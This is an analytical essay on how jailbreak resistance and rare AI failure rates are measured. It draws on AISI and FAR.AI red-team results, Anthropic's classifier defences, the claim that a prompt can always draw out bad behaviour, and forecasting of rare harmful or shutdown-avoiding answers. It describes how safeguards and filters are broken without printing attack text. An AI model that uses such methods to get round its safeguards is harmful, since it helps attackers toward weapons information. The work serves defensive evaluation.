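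For these reasons, testers increasingly report robustness as the time or money needed to break a system. For decades, safe makers have rated safes by how long they resist a break-in, rather than by what fraction of people could open them. A TL-30 rating means that a safe held out for 30 minutes against testers with common tools.

### From ten minutes to seven hours

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested safeguards for longer than most organisations outside the AI companies. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, says that AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. The jailbroken models answered forbidden questions about as accurately as similar models with no safeguards.

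Jailbreaks now take longer to find, at least for the best-defended models. AISI compared two leading models, released six months apart, on requests related to biological misuse. An expert broke the earlier model in 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness. Breaking the later model required a new jailbreak and took more than seven hours, about 40 times as much effort.

The 40-fold increase comes from comparing one pair of models in biology, the domain that companies defend most heavily, so it doesn't show that the effort required rises 40-fold every six months. AISI found that basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some other recent models, and that requests outside biology were often much easier to get answered. Models with openly published weights are even harder to protect, because anyone who downloads one can cheaply remove its training to refuse and switch off any filters.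 The hours measure how long AISI's experts took to find a jailbreak. A novice would need far longer to find one, but perhaps only minutes to copy a published one.

In data from the agent competition, AISI found almost no relationship between how capable a model is and how well it resists attacks. A model's score on a standard science benchmark accounted for less than 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk from December 2025, Xander Davies, who leads AISI's red team (the group that plays the attacker), attributes the improvements to engineering investment rather than to greater capability.

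The April 2026 jailbreak of GPT-5.5 fits this pattern. It took six hours in hacking, about as long as the more resistant model of AISI's earlier pair had taken in biology. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration error prevented AISI from checking whether the final version worked. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes a session with another, unnamed system. The system at first refused a request for a lethal mixture, but gave a full recipe after AISI's software had sent it thousands of automated prompts.

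Automation makes expert hours a less useful measure of how hard a system is to jailbreak. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. When software does the searching, the difficulty depends more on computing power and on how many queries the developer allows. Developers can also automate the search, and OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU-hours, or about 80 years on a single GPU, to look for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 before and around its release. It says it will keep searching while the model is in use.

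### Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic introduced the best-documented defence, *Constitutional Classifiers*, in early 2025. It wrote a list of permitted and forbidden content, the "constitution", and used language models to generate training examples from it. It then trained two classifiers on them, one to check users' prompts and one to check the model's answers. Paid testers found no universal jailbreak in more than 3,000 hours of attempts on a prototype. One participant did find a universal jailbreak when Anthropic opened a later version to the public for a week.

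The 2025 system refused 0.38% of ordinary traffic and required 23% more computing. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempt to make the system stronger while using less computing. Testers had found attacks in which neither the prompt nor the answer looked harmful by itself, so Anthropic built an *exchange classifier* that reads the two together. This worked better but required 50% more computing. Anthropic then put a small classifier in front of a larger one, so that the larger one had to read only suspicious exchanges.

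In the final version, a *linear probe* does the first screening. A probe is a simple formula that uses the protected model's internal activations to estimate whether the conversation is harmful. The model has already computed these activations, so the probe adds almost no computation. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and the system bases its decision on a weighted average of the two scores. The final version needs only 3.5% of the extra computing that the older system did.

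Testers earned bounties for getting detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as a *high-risk vulnerability* if it got answers to more than five of the eight, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's. In the table, a jailbreak is universal only if it got answers that detailed to all eight. The 95% intervals assume that discoveries follow a Poisson distribution.

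| System | Test queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per thousand queries (95% interval) | Universal jailbreaks in the bounty programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design: separate prompt and answer classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 (0.010 to 0.032) | 4, after 27 hours on average |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 (0.001 to 0.032) | 1, after 100 hours |
| Two-stage classifier | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 (0.003 to 0.021) | None |
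| Final version with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 (0.0001 to 0.028) | None |

The rate for the final version is about a quarter of the rate for the older design, but the evidence for this improvement is thin. At the older rate, testers would have found an average of 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries, and one or none about 12% of the time. The evidence is stronger if we pool the three newer systems, which had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. If the older and newer designs were equally weak, a split at least this favourable to the newer ones would occur about 4% of the time. Even this calculation does not account for changes in the bounties, the questions and the protected model.

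The bounty programme also made the two-stage system look more secure than it was. Participants found no universal jailbreak, but Cunningham and colleagues disclose in a footnote that experts outside the programme found some, using automated tools and substantial effort. Testers found no universal jailbreak for the final version in an estimated 1,736 hours, which is a good result, but the same kind of expert might still find one.

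Converting these rates to nines would greatly overstate the classifiers' reliability. A rate of 0.005 per thousand queries is one in 200,000, or 5.3 nines per query. But most of those queries are steps in a search that needs to succeed only once. After that, the jailbreak may work on nearly every question until the developer notices and fixes it. The 30 hours the tester spent finding the final version's single vulnerability are easier to interpret.

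A developer could block more attacks by making the classifiers stricter, but they would also refuse more legitimate queries. The final version flagged 0.05% of ordinary traffic in a month-long trial. For the chatbot imagined earlier, with 20 billion queries a week, that rate would mean 10 million refusals a week. If one query in ten million is dangerous, as in that example, only 2,000 a week would be. Even if the classifier caught all of them, it would stop about 5,000 harmless queries for each dangerous one.

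### Four models, the same 1,500 attacks

Companies usually test their own models, each in its own way, so their results are hard to compare. In *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Timm, Struppek and colleagues tried identical attacks on four companies' models in July 2026. The team, from the California AI security nonprofit FAR.AI, collected 67 techniques, mostly from public sources, and randomly combined them into 1,000 attacks. An experienced tester then put together another 500 by hand.

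The team used 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and hacking. It first tried each attack on 8 requests per domain. Attacks that worked on at least half went on to 24 new requests, and those that again worked on at least half went on to all 72. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75% of the 72.

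| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-designed attacks | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |

The team found 448 universal jailbreaks for Grok and 249 for Gemini. More than three-quarters of the expert's attacks on Grok were universal in at least one domain, even though the expert hadn't tailored them to any model. Without a jailbreak, the models looked much safer. When the team asked each of the 360 questions ten times, Grok gave a harmful answer at least once to 15 of them, and Gemini to one.

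The dollar figures assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, and they vary with the estimation method. The team's more elaborate estimate, which accounts for near-duplicate jailbreaks and the cost of confirming that a jailbreak works reliably, is $102 to $206 for Grok and $307 to $581 for Gemini across the domains where the team found jailbreaks. The ranking stayed the same under every setting the team tried.

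In biology, the team found no universal jailbreaks for any of the four models. Filters probably explain much of this, since all four companies' systems blocked most of the plain biology requests before the model could reply. The automated grader may also have contributed, because a human check found that it had missed a third of the genuine biology jailbreaks in the sample. If it missed a third of every attack's successes, an attack that always worked would score only 67%, below the 75% threshold. The misses can't be that evenly spread, because the same method found ten universal biology jailbreaks in the older Grok 4.3. Even so, the zeros for Grok and Gemini are weaker evidence than they appear.

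Grader error is a less likely explanation for the zeros of Claude and GPT. People read 200 replies to jailbreak attempts from the slightly older Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 and, after a second check, judged that none of the attempts had really succeeded.

Many universal jailbreaks could exist even though 1,500 attacks found none. By the rule of three, a thousand random failures support a claim that at most 0.3% of the possible combinations work. FAR.AI's techniques can form more than 100 million combinations, so 300,000 of them could still be universal jailbreaks. The 500 expert attacks aren't a random sample, so the rule doesn't apply to them, but they add evidence because attacks that worked very well on Grok and Gemini had no comparable success here.

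The test doesn't show how the two models would fare against attackers who learn from each reply, because FAR.AI deliberately left out methods that adapt to their target, including the kind of automated search that AISI announced in February. The $14,200 is therefore a lower bound on the cost of one fairly simple search, and another might cost less. Even $14,200 is a small sum for a government or a well-funded criminal group. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI calls the results a floor and not "a clean bill of health".

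According to CybersecAsia's *New AI jailbreak techniques expose limits of safety defenses, prompt industry response*, researchers at Amazon jailbroke Claude Fable 5 shortly after its launch, and the U.S. government then imposed export controls that led to a temporary shutdown. Anthropic restored the model with a new classifier, which it claims blocks that jailbreak in over 99% of cases. If this account is right, the repaired model has only about two nines of reliability against an attack Anthropic already knew about.

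The progress is still considerable. FAR.AI's newsletter *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025) reported critical weaknesses in the safeguards of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, earlier models from the two companies that did best in 2026. Timm and colleagues attribute the progress to more than a year of work on layered defences. Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, was "until recently fairly bearish" about such defences, according to *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview with him about the results.

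### Errors are rare but never far away

Language models share this problem with earlier neural networks. In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that they could make an image classifier mislabel a photograph by changing its pixels so slightly that people saw no difference. Researchers call such inputs *adversarial examples*. Many defences were proposed over the following years, but other researchers broke most of them, often within months, by designing an attack for each one.

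A low error rate doesn't rule out such examples, for a geometric reason that Nic Ford, Justin Gilmer and colleagues set out in 2019. Suppose that someone adds random noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value of an image, and that the classifier gets only one noisy image in a billion wrong. A theorem about the normal distribution implies that at least half of the noisy images lie within 6σ of one it misclassifies. By comparison, a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values, so the noise typically moves it by √150,000 × σ, or about 388σ. The noise almost never causes an error because it almost never moves the image in the right direction, but an attacker who can work out that direction needs to move the image less than one-sixtieth as far.

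Making the classifier more reliable against random noise gives surprisingly little protection against an attacker. If it got one noisy image in a trillion wrong instead of one in a billion, the attacker would have to change the image by 7σ instead of 6σ, or about 17% more.

Superhuman skill doesn't solve the problem either. KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go, is stronger than any human player. In 2022 and 2023, a group including Gleave trained another program specifically to exploit KataGo. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, though human amateurs could beat it. Kellin Pelrine, a good amateur who also worked on FAR.AI's leaderboard, learned its strategy and beat top Go programs without a computer's help. KataGo's developers retrained it against the attack. In 2024, researchers tested this defence and two others, and newly trained opponents beat all three.

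Go ought to be an easy case for reliability, because the rules are fixed, nobody disputes who won, and the program learned by playing against an opponent that was trying to win. A chatbot is a harder case because it has to handle every language and topic, and its developers can't state precisely which answers are harmful.

### Can some prompt always draw out a bad answer?

Yotam Wolf and co-authors argued in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023) that training can't fix this as long as it leaves any chance of the unwanted behaviour. They treat a language model as a probability distribution P over texts and write it as a mixture:

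P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊,

where P₋ is a badly behaved component, P₊ is everything else, and α is the weight of the bad component. Safety training makes α small. But a prompt is evidence about which component is writing, and the model's continuation shifts towards the component that fits the prompt better. By Bayes' rule, the odds in favour of P₋ after a prompt s are

α/(1 − α) × P₋(s)/P₊(s).

Suppose that the attacker can write a prompt in which each sentence is e^β times as likely under P₋ as under P₊. After n sentences, the odds are about αe^(βn). To reach odds of 1/ε, the prompt therefore needs about

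n = [ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε)] / β sentences.

With α = 10⁻³, β = 1 and odds of 99 to 1, the prompt has to be about 12 sentences long. If better training reduces α to 10⁻⁹, the bad component appears a million times less often in ordinary use, but the attacker needs only about 26 sentences, roughly twice as many. The pattern is the same as with the images.

The conclusion depends on two assumptions. The first, that α isn't zero, is easy to meet because a language model gives almost every possible text some tiny probability. The second, stronger assumption is that the model contains a component that stays badly behaved throughout a long prompt and stays distinguishable from the rest by at least β per sentence. If training makes the two components respond alike to suspicious prompts, β shrinks and the prompt needed may become too long for the model to read. Nobody has measured α or β for a commercial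 model in a way that would settle whether these assumptions hold.

The theorem also shows only that a suitable prompt exists. Finding it could take ten minutes or longer than anyone would try, and AISI and FAR.AI measure how long it takes. A bank password can also be guessed in principle, but customers' money is reasonably safe because guessing takes too long. Unlike for passwords, there is no mathematical argument that the search must be slow for language models.

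### Filters, bans and repairs

The proof by Wolf and co-authors covers only the text that a model produces, but most companies now also rely on other safeguards, such as filters. A filter can block a harmful answer that the model has written before the user sees it, so a successful attack has to get past both the model and the filter with the same prompt.

This means the theorem doesn't apply to filters, but they can still be broken. Filters that can interpret a conversation are also learned systems, so they have adversarial examples too. The outside experts who broke Anthropic's two-stage system had to defeat its classifiers as well as the model. A company can make a filter very strict. OpenAI reports that its hacking safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models. It acknowledges that this inconveniences legitimate users,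 who can retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model.

OpenAI looks for suspicious patterns across conversations and can restrict or ban an account, which makes it harder to search for jailbreaks. Suppose that an attacker needs 200,000 queries on average to find a jailbreak, as the rate for Anthropic's final version implies, and that a company bans accounts after an average of 1,000 such queries (an invented figure). The attacker then needs about 200 accounts, which may be hard to get if the company also checks identities. But an attacker who buys a finished jailbreak needs only one account and a few queries, which may be too few to form a suspicious pattern.

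A company has to learn about a jailbreak before it can fix it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that companies can usually fix the jailbreaks they know about, but that researchers have no safe and reliable way to report them. Companies can't get a full count of successful attacks from their own records, because their monitors miss the most successful ones, so there is no trustworthy figure for how often real attackers succeed.

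Finally, if several models are capable enough to help with a weapon, an attacker can choose whichever is cheapest to break. In FAR.AI's comparison, the lowest cost was $58, even though two companies had pushed the cost of breaking their own models above $14,200.

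## Can very low failure rates be measured?

A team can measure a failure rate directly if it can run enough trials to see some failures. The results on language models described earlier were obtained this way. But the strictest limits for high-stakes systems are so low that a team could test for years, see no failures, and still not know whether the system met them.

### The argument of 1993

Under the rule of three, showing that software fails at most 10⁻⁹ times per hour requires three billion failure-free hours (about 342,000 years). Two papers published in 1993 report unsuccessful searches for a way to show this without that many hours.

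Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considers how long it would take to test a system with a 10⁻⁹ chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, which is ten times stricter than 10⁻⁹ per hour. A single copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. Testing ten thousand copies at once would still take an average of 114 years to produce one failure, which is too few for a confident estimate.

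Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, then considered *reliability growth models*, which predict a program's future failure rate from how quickly the rate has fallen as programmers fixed bugs. In one experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs after the first fix and on 0.08% after the sixth. The logarithms of the failure rates lay close to a straight line, so Butler and Finelli extended the line to the rate they needed, which was 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input for software that handles ten inputs a second. The line reached that rate after 23 fixes. Even a perfectly accurate growth model wouldn't have saved much time, because the 23rd bug would be so rare that testers would need about 340,000 years to come across it.

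Littlewood and Strigini explained in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993) why debugging slows down like this. The faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves the program less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A program with a thousand such faults would fail about every five years, and fixing one would lower the failure rate by only a thousandth.

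Both papers argued that nobody could demonstrate this level of reliability before the software was used, though neither claimed that such software was impossible to build. Even a long record of reliable use can end abruptly. Littlewood and Strigini mentioned the Bell telephone switches, which reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990.

Butler and Finelli found one exception, which matters for AI. If a system gets one input a day in use, but testers can run an input in a tenth of a second, the testing time falls from 1.14 million years to 1.3 years. They didn't think this would help with flight controls, which handle ten or more inputs a second. They also pointed out that testers must check whether each answer is correct, which often takes much longer than producing it.

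### What earlier evidence can add

Nobody tests a system in complete ignorance of how engineers built it. Bayesian statistics can include such knowledge as a *prior*, a probability distribution that describes what an assessor believes about the failure rate before testing. Littlewood and Strigini used a prior with two adjustable numbers, a and b. After t₀ hours without a failure, the probability that the system survives another t hours is

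P(survival) = [(b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t)]ᵃ.

An assessor with no prior opinion sets a = 1 and b = 0. The probability that a system runs for a further time t without failing, after already running for t₀ without failing, is then t₀/(t₀ + t). This is one half when t equals t₀, so a system that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has an even chance of running for another 1,000. To have an even chance of surviving a billion more hours, it must first run for a billion hours without a failure.

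The formula adds b to t₀, so prior belief works like extra hours of testing. Suppose an assessor wants even odds that a system will run for a million hours without failing, but can test it for only a thousand. With a = 1, b has to be 999,000, so the assessor must have believed the odds were almost even before the test began.

A good development process could in principle justify such a strong belief, but evidence for any process accumulates slowly. If a process has succeeded on all of n earlier projects, an assessor with no other information should expect it to succeed on the next with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the probability of failure is still one in twelve. Success means the product met its very low limit on failure rate, which few teams could confirm for even one past project.

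To choose a prior, the assessor has to specify a whole curve, including parts for which there is no evidence, and a choice that looks harmless can make the result too optimistic. *Conservative Bayesian inference* instead requires only a limited statement from the assessor, such as "I am 90% confident that the system fails on at most one demand in 10,000". The calculation then uses the prior that gives the worst result among all those that fit the statement. Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020), in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, proposed using this method for neural networks and basing the statement on evidence from training and verification.

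Suppose this assessor wants 99% confidence in a weaker claim, that the system fails on at most one demand in 1,000. The worst prior consistent with the statement puts 90% of the probability at exactly 10⁻⁴ and the other 10% just above 10⁻³. Each clean test slightly favours the lower rate, and n of them multiply its odds by about e^(0.0009n). Reaching 99% confidence means raising those odds from 9:1 to 99:1, which takes about 2,700 clean tests. The usual calculation, without the prior, requires about 4,600, so the prior reduces the testing by roughly 40%.

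For the stronger claim of 10⁻⁴, this assessor's confidence stays at 90% however long the test runs without a failure. The worst prior now puts the remaining 10% of the probability just above 10⁻⁴, where a clean record is almost exactly as likely as it is at 10⁻⁴.

An assessor can claim higher reliability from the same tests if there is reason to think the system has no faults. With 90% confidence in perfection, the expected failure probability after n demands without a failure is at most about 0.04/n, compared with roughly 1/n for someone with no prior opinion. That is about 25 times lower, but a claim of 10⁻⁹ per demand would still take about 40 million demands without a failure. Zhao and colleagues want developers of safety-critical networks to aim for possible perfection. Perfection is hard to believe of a large network because researchers find adversarial examples so easily, and it isn't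 well defined for tasks on which people disagree about the right answer.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini wrote that the lowest failure rate testing can support depends on the system and on how much testing someone will pay for. They denied having set a fixed limit, though people often cite the 1993 papers as proof that testing can't support claims below 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ failures per demand. Ashmore, in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014), likewise argued that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. By 2011 computers had become cheap enough to simulate very long tests. Littlewood and Strigini thought this shifted the doubt to whether engineers could trust the test equipment and the *oracle*, which decides whether an answer is correct.

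### Ten failures in a billion answers

Language models have taken this change much further. The chatbot imagined earlier, with 20 billion queries a week, answers three billion in about a day. If someone could verify that it made no serious mistakes in that time, that day's traffic would support a claim of 10⁻⁹ failures per query. AI agents would take longer to test because their failure limits are per hour. Anthropic's 30,000 agents would need more than 11 years to work three billion hours.

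The hard part is being sure that there were no mistakes. People can't read three billion answers, so developers use a *grader*, usually another language model, to flag the bad ones. Suppose that a model behaves dangerously in one answer in 100 million, a rate of 10⁻⁸, and that the grader wrongly flags one harmless answer in a thousand. A billion answers would then include about 10 dangerous ones, and the grader would flag about a million harmless ones. Even if it caught every dangerous answer, only about one flagged answer in 100,000 would be dangerous.

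People could check the flags, but they make mistakes too. At a minute each, a million flags would keep eight people busy for a year, which a large company could afford. But if the reviewers wrongly confirm one false alarm in a thousand, they'll report about 1,010 dangerous answers instead of 10, and the estimate will be about 100 times too high. The real cases would outnumber the mistaken ones only if reviewers wrongly confirmed fewer than one false alarm in 100,000.

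Statisticians can sometimes subtract false alarms instead of checking them one by one. If f is the grader's false-alarm rate, s is the share of dangerous answers that it catches, and q is the share of all answers that it flags, the true rate is

p = (q − f) / (s − f).

This works well when p is much larger than f. Here f is 100,000 times larger than p, so even a tiny error in f ruins the result. Measuring f to within 10⁻⁸ would take about 40 trillion answers already known to be harmless, which is 38 years of the chatbot's traffic.

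Dangerous answers that the grader misses are even harder to count. Reading unflagged answers at random to find them would be impractical, because fewer than one in 100 million is dangerous. A team can plant known dangerous answers and see how many the grader catches, but this gives the right value of s only if the planted answers resemble the real ones. Real graders can miss many dangerous answers, as the one used by Timm and colleagues did with biology jailbreaks.

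Adding another grader could help if it made different mistakes. If its false-alarm rate were one in a thousand and independent of the first grader's, it would reduce the million false alarms to a thousand, few enough for people to check very carefully. But two language models may well misjudge the same answers, and the second would then remove far fewer false alarms.

The problem is much smaller for failures that leave an unmistakable trace, such as a deleted database or a connection to a computer outside the test, because software can search for these with very few false alarms. Anthropic found its three break-ins by searching old records. Subtly wrong medical advice and plausible but flawed safety analyses leave no such trace.

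### Forecasting from the worst queries

Testers usually record only whether an answer was good or bad. A query that produces a bad answer one time in a thousand and one that does so one time in a trillion will both normally pass a single test, so the record doesn't distinguish them. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) therefore measures each query's *elicitation probability*, the probability that one sampled answer to the query shows the behaviour in question.

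The probability that a model answers a given request harmfully is often small but above zero. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five fairly small open models without jailbreaks. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely next word, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When the team sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the most resistant model, the two figures were 0.3% and 17.9%.

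All five results depend on a grader that is right far more than 99.9% of the time. If it wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, then after 10,000 tries 63% of requests will seem to have produced a harmful answer, even if the model never gave one. A false-alarm rate of 2 in 100,000 would be enough to produce Olmo's 17.9%. The rate would have to be higher to account for the weaker models' results.

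Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, wanted to predict the worst query in a large deployment from a small test. They convert each elicitation probability p into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

which rises as p rises and spreads out the very small values. *Extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, says that under fairly general conditions the largest values in a big sample follow one of three types of distribution. The team assumes that the scores follow the type called the Gumbel distribution. For a Gumbel distribution with location μ and scale β, the share of queries that score above ψ is

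S(ψ) = 1 − exp(−e^(−(ψ − μ)/β)).

For high scores, the inner exponential is tiny. Since 1 − e^(−ε) is close to ε when ε is small, S(ψ) is close to e^(−(ψ − μ)/β). Taking logarithms gives a straight line,

log S(ψ) = aψ + b, with a = −1/β and b = μ/β.

The team fits this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extends it. To find the score Q that only one query in n exceeds, set S equal to 1/n. Then −log n = aQ + b, so

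Q = −(log n + b)/a.

The published paper prints this last step with −b in place of +b, which is a slip.

Suppose that in a test of a thousand or so queries, the top 1% have an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶ and the top 0.1% have at least 10⁻⁴. The scores at these two points are −2.63 and −2.22, so the score rises by 0.405 each time n grows tenfold. The top 0.001% is two more tenfold steps away, at −2.22 + 0.81 = −1.41. Converting back gives p = exp(−e^1.41), or about 0.017. In a deployment with 100,000 queries, the worst one should therefore produce the behaviour about once in every 60 tries, although no query in the test did so more than about once in 10,000. (With the misprinted sign, the same data would give 0.996.)

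The same calculation is easier with powers of ten. Each rise of 0.405 in the score divides −log p by 1.5, so p goes from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴, then to 10^(−2.67), and then to 10^(−1.78), which is 0.017. The forecast is sensitive to the last few points. If the top 0.1% had reached only 3 × 10⁻⁵ instead of 10⁻⁴, the forecast would be about 0.003.

For the main experiments, a language model wrote 100,000 queries on each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. The team measured how likely four Claude models were to reply with a specific sentence containing the harmful information. They could calculate this probability directly from a model's word probabilities, which let them measure extremely small values without a grader. They then used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest such probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries.

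Of the forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all sample sizes, 72% were. Underestimates are the dangerous errors, because they make a model look safer than it is. The method, which fits a line to the ten worst queries, underestimated the risk 34% of the time. A simpler method that fits a log-normal curve to all the queries did so 72% of the time.

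Across all sample sizes, the forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of 50. If 72% of them were off by a factor of ten at most, the other 28% must have been off by a typical factor of at least 3,000. The method is usually about right, but its large errors would make it of little use to an airline regulator. A developer could still use it as a warning that a behaviour absent from testing is likely to appear after release.

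The team also tried more realistic measures. They sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked for a keyword that indicated useful instructions. In 75% of cases they correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time. In another experiment, they gave a model 100,000 sets of background instructions and multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. On questions where no instructions in the test had made the model prefer the bad option, their forecasts of that option's highest probability were off by 0.14 on average, compared with 0.18 for the log-normal method. A model's answers to such questions may be a poor guide to what it would do as an agent.

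A large deployment can fail even if no single query has a high elicitation probability. If a million queries each have an elicitation probability of one in a million, the chance of at least one bad answer is 63%. Jones and colleagues also forecast this total risk from a test of 1,000 queries, with an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude.

They never extended the line by more than three powers of ten, because checking a longer forecast would have taken millions or billions of queries. Going from a test of 1,000 queries to the imagined chatbot's trillion a year means extending it by nine powers of ten. Butler and Finelli had warned about this kind of extrapolation in 1993. Researchers can compare prediction methods only where failures are common enough to count, and the method that does best there may not do best where failures are extremely rare.

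### Estimating what ordinary sampling would miss

*Importance sampling*, an older technique, deliberately makes failures more common in testing, then corrects the estimate to account for this. Suppose a model fails on one in 100 million ordinary inputs. A tester draws inputs from a different distribution, in which the inputs that cause failures are a million times as common. Out of 10,000 samples, about 100 now fail. Each counts as one-millionth of a failure, so the estimate is 100/10,000 × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁸, which is the true rate. In general, if p(x) is the probability of an input in ordinary use and q(x) is its probability in the test, each failure has weight p(x)/q(x).

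It is hard to find a distribution with enough failures in it. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compares two ways of doing this with *activation extrapolation*, which doesn't require observing any failures. Wu and Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, used very small language models of one, two and four layers and tried to estimate how often random text of a given kind would make the model choose a particular next word. They ran about 4.3 billion samples to find the true probabilities, which lay between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, and then allowed each method only 65,536 runs of the model.

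Both importance-sampling methods used the model's gradients, which indicate how a small change to the input would affect the output. One adjusted the probability of each input word separately. The other changed one word at a time in a random walk, which let it find combinations of words that jointly affected the output. The first did better on the smaller models and the second on the larger ones, probably because word combinations matter more in larger models.

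The better of the two activation-extrapolation methods takes the model's internal activations just before it outputs a word and splits each into two uncorrelated parts. It treats the parts as independent and pairs every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 real samples into 65,536², or about 4.3 billion, artificial ones. It then counts how many of these would produce the target word. The other method fits a bell curve to the gap between the target word's score and the highest score, and uses the curve's tail to estimate how often the target word would score highest.

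Importance sampling did best, followed by pairing the parts. The bell curve was barely better than guessing the same probability every time. Wu and Hilton remained interested in activation extrapolation because importance sampling can work only if somebody finds inputs that cause the failure. They gave the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a function that scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can find an input that produces a chosen output. Importance sampling would fail completely on this model, but the probability of a chosen output is easy to work out by treating the output as random.

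This weakness may have affected the original comparison. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out that for the rarest words, importance sampling often found no failures and returned an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton's error measure is infinite for an estimate of zero, so they first adjusted every method's results with a curve fitted to the true probabilities, which a developer who needed the estimate wouldn't have.

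Parulekar and Liu therefore devised an error measure that stays finite at zero, with a setting for how much more it penalizes underestimating a risk than overestimating it. They also built a method that breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. For example, an event with a probability of 10⁻⁹ can be split into nine successive steps, each with a probability of one in ten. At each step, the method keeps the activations closest to producing the target word, copies them, and varies the copies slightly.

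The best method depended on how much overestimates and underestimates mattered. When they mattered about equally, the new method beat the paired-parts method on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied on the two-layer model. When underestimates mattered much more, the paired-parts method could do better because it tends to estimate too high, which a safety assessor would normally prefer to estimating too low. All these experiments involve a single word from a tiny model, and Wu and Hilton acknowledge that the behaviour people worry about would unfold over long answers or many actions.

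Angell and colleagues extended importance sampling to complete answers from ordinary chat models. They added a direction to the model's internal activations that made it less likely to refuse, sampled answers from this altered model, and weighted each one by how likely the original model was to write it. With 500 samples they could estimate probabilities of about 10⁻⁴, where the same number of ordinary samples would usually include no harmful answer. The estimates matched those from 10 to 20 times as many ordinary samples.

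The method estimates how often the grader would flag the original model's answers, including false alarms, so it doesn't solve the grader problem. It also requires access to a model's internals, which outsiders don't have for the leading commercial models. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) addresses the case where that access is unavailable.

### When an estimate stops applying

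Every method so far estimates a failure rate for some distribution of inputs. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to 1% of queries of a certain type, and such queries make up one in a million. They then contribute 10⁻⁸ to the failure rate. If a new product attracts users who ask such questions a thousand times as often, the contribution rises to 10⁻⁵, even though the model hasn't changed.

Angell and colleagues found that rephrasing a request, without trying to get round the safeguards, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several powers of ten. A measurement for one phrasing is therefore a poor guide to what users will get. They instead measure the risk for many queries and use extreme value theory to predict it for new ones, which works if the new queries come from the same source as the old. Jones and colleagues make the same assumption, and they leave out attackers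 who change their approach after seeing the model's replies.

Conservative Bayesian inference has the same limitation, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge. The calculations they describe assume a fixed system, independent demands and a constant operational profile. Other researchers have begun to relax these assumptions, but Zhao and colleagues call changes in the profile a major challenge for any safety argument based on past operation.

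Littlewood and Strigini observed that a bad fix can make a program less reliable by any amount. After a fix, engineers can regain their confidence only by running the new version for a long time without a failure. Retraining a neural network changes its weights all at once, so it is harder to argue that the update left most of the system alone than it is after a small correction to ordinary code.

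Developers also replace their leading models every few months, which limits the evidence about each one. In three months, Anthropic's agents run for a total of about 66 million hours. Even if they all used one model and somebody verified that it never failed, the record would only support a claim that its failure rate is at most 4.6 × 10⁻⁸ per agent-hour. That is 46 times the aviation limit, and the count would start again with the next model. An assessor could carry over some confidence from the old model, but would need evidence that the two fail in similar ways.

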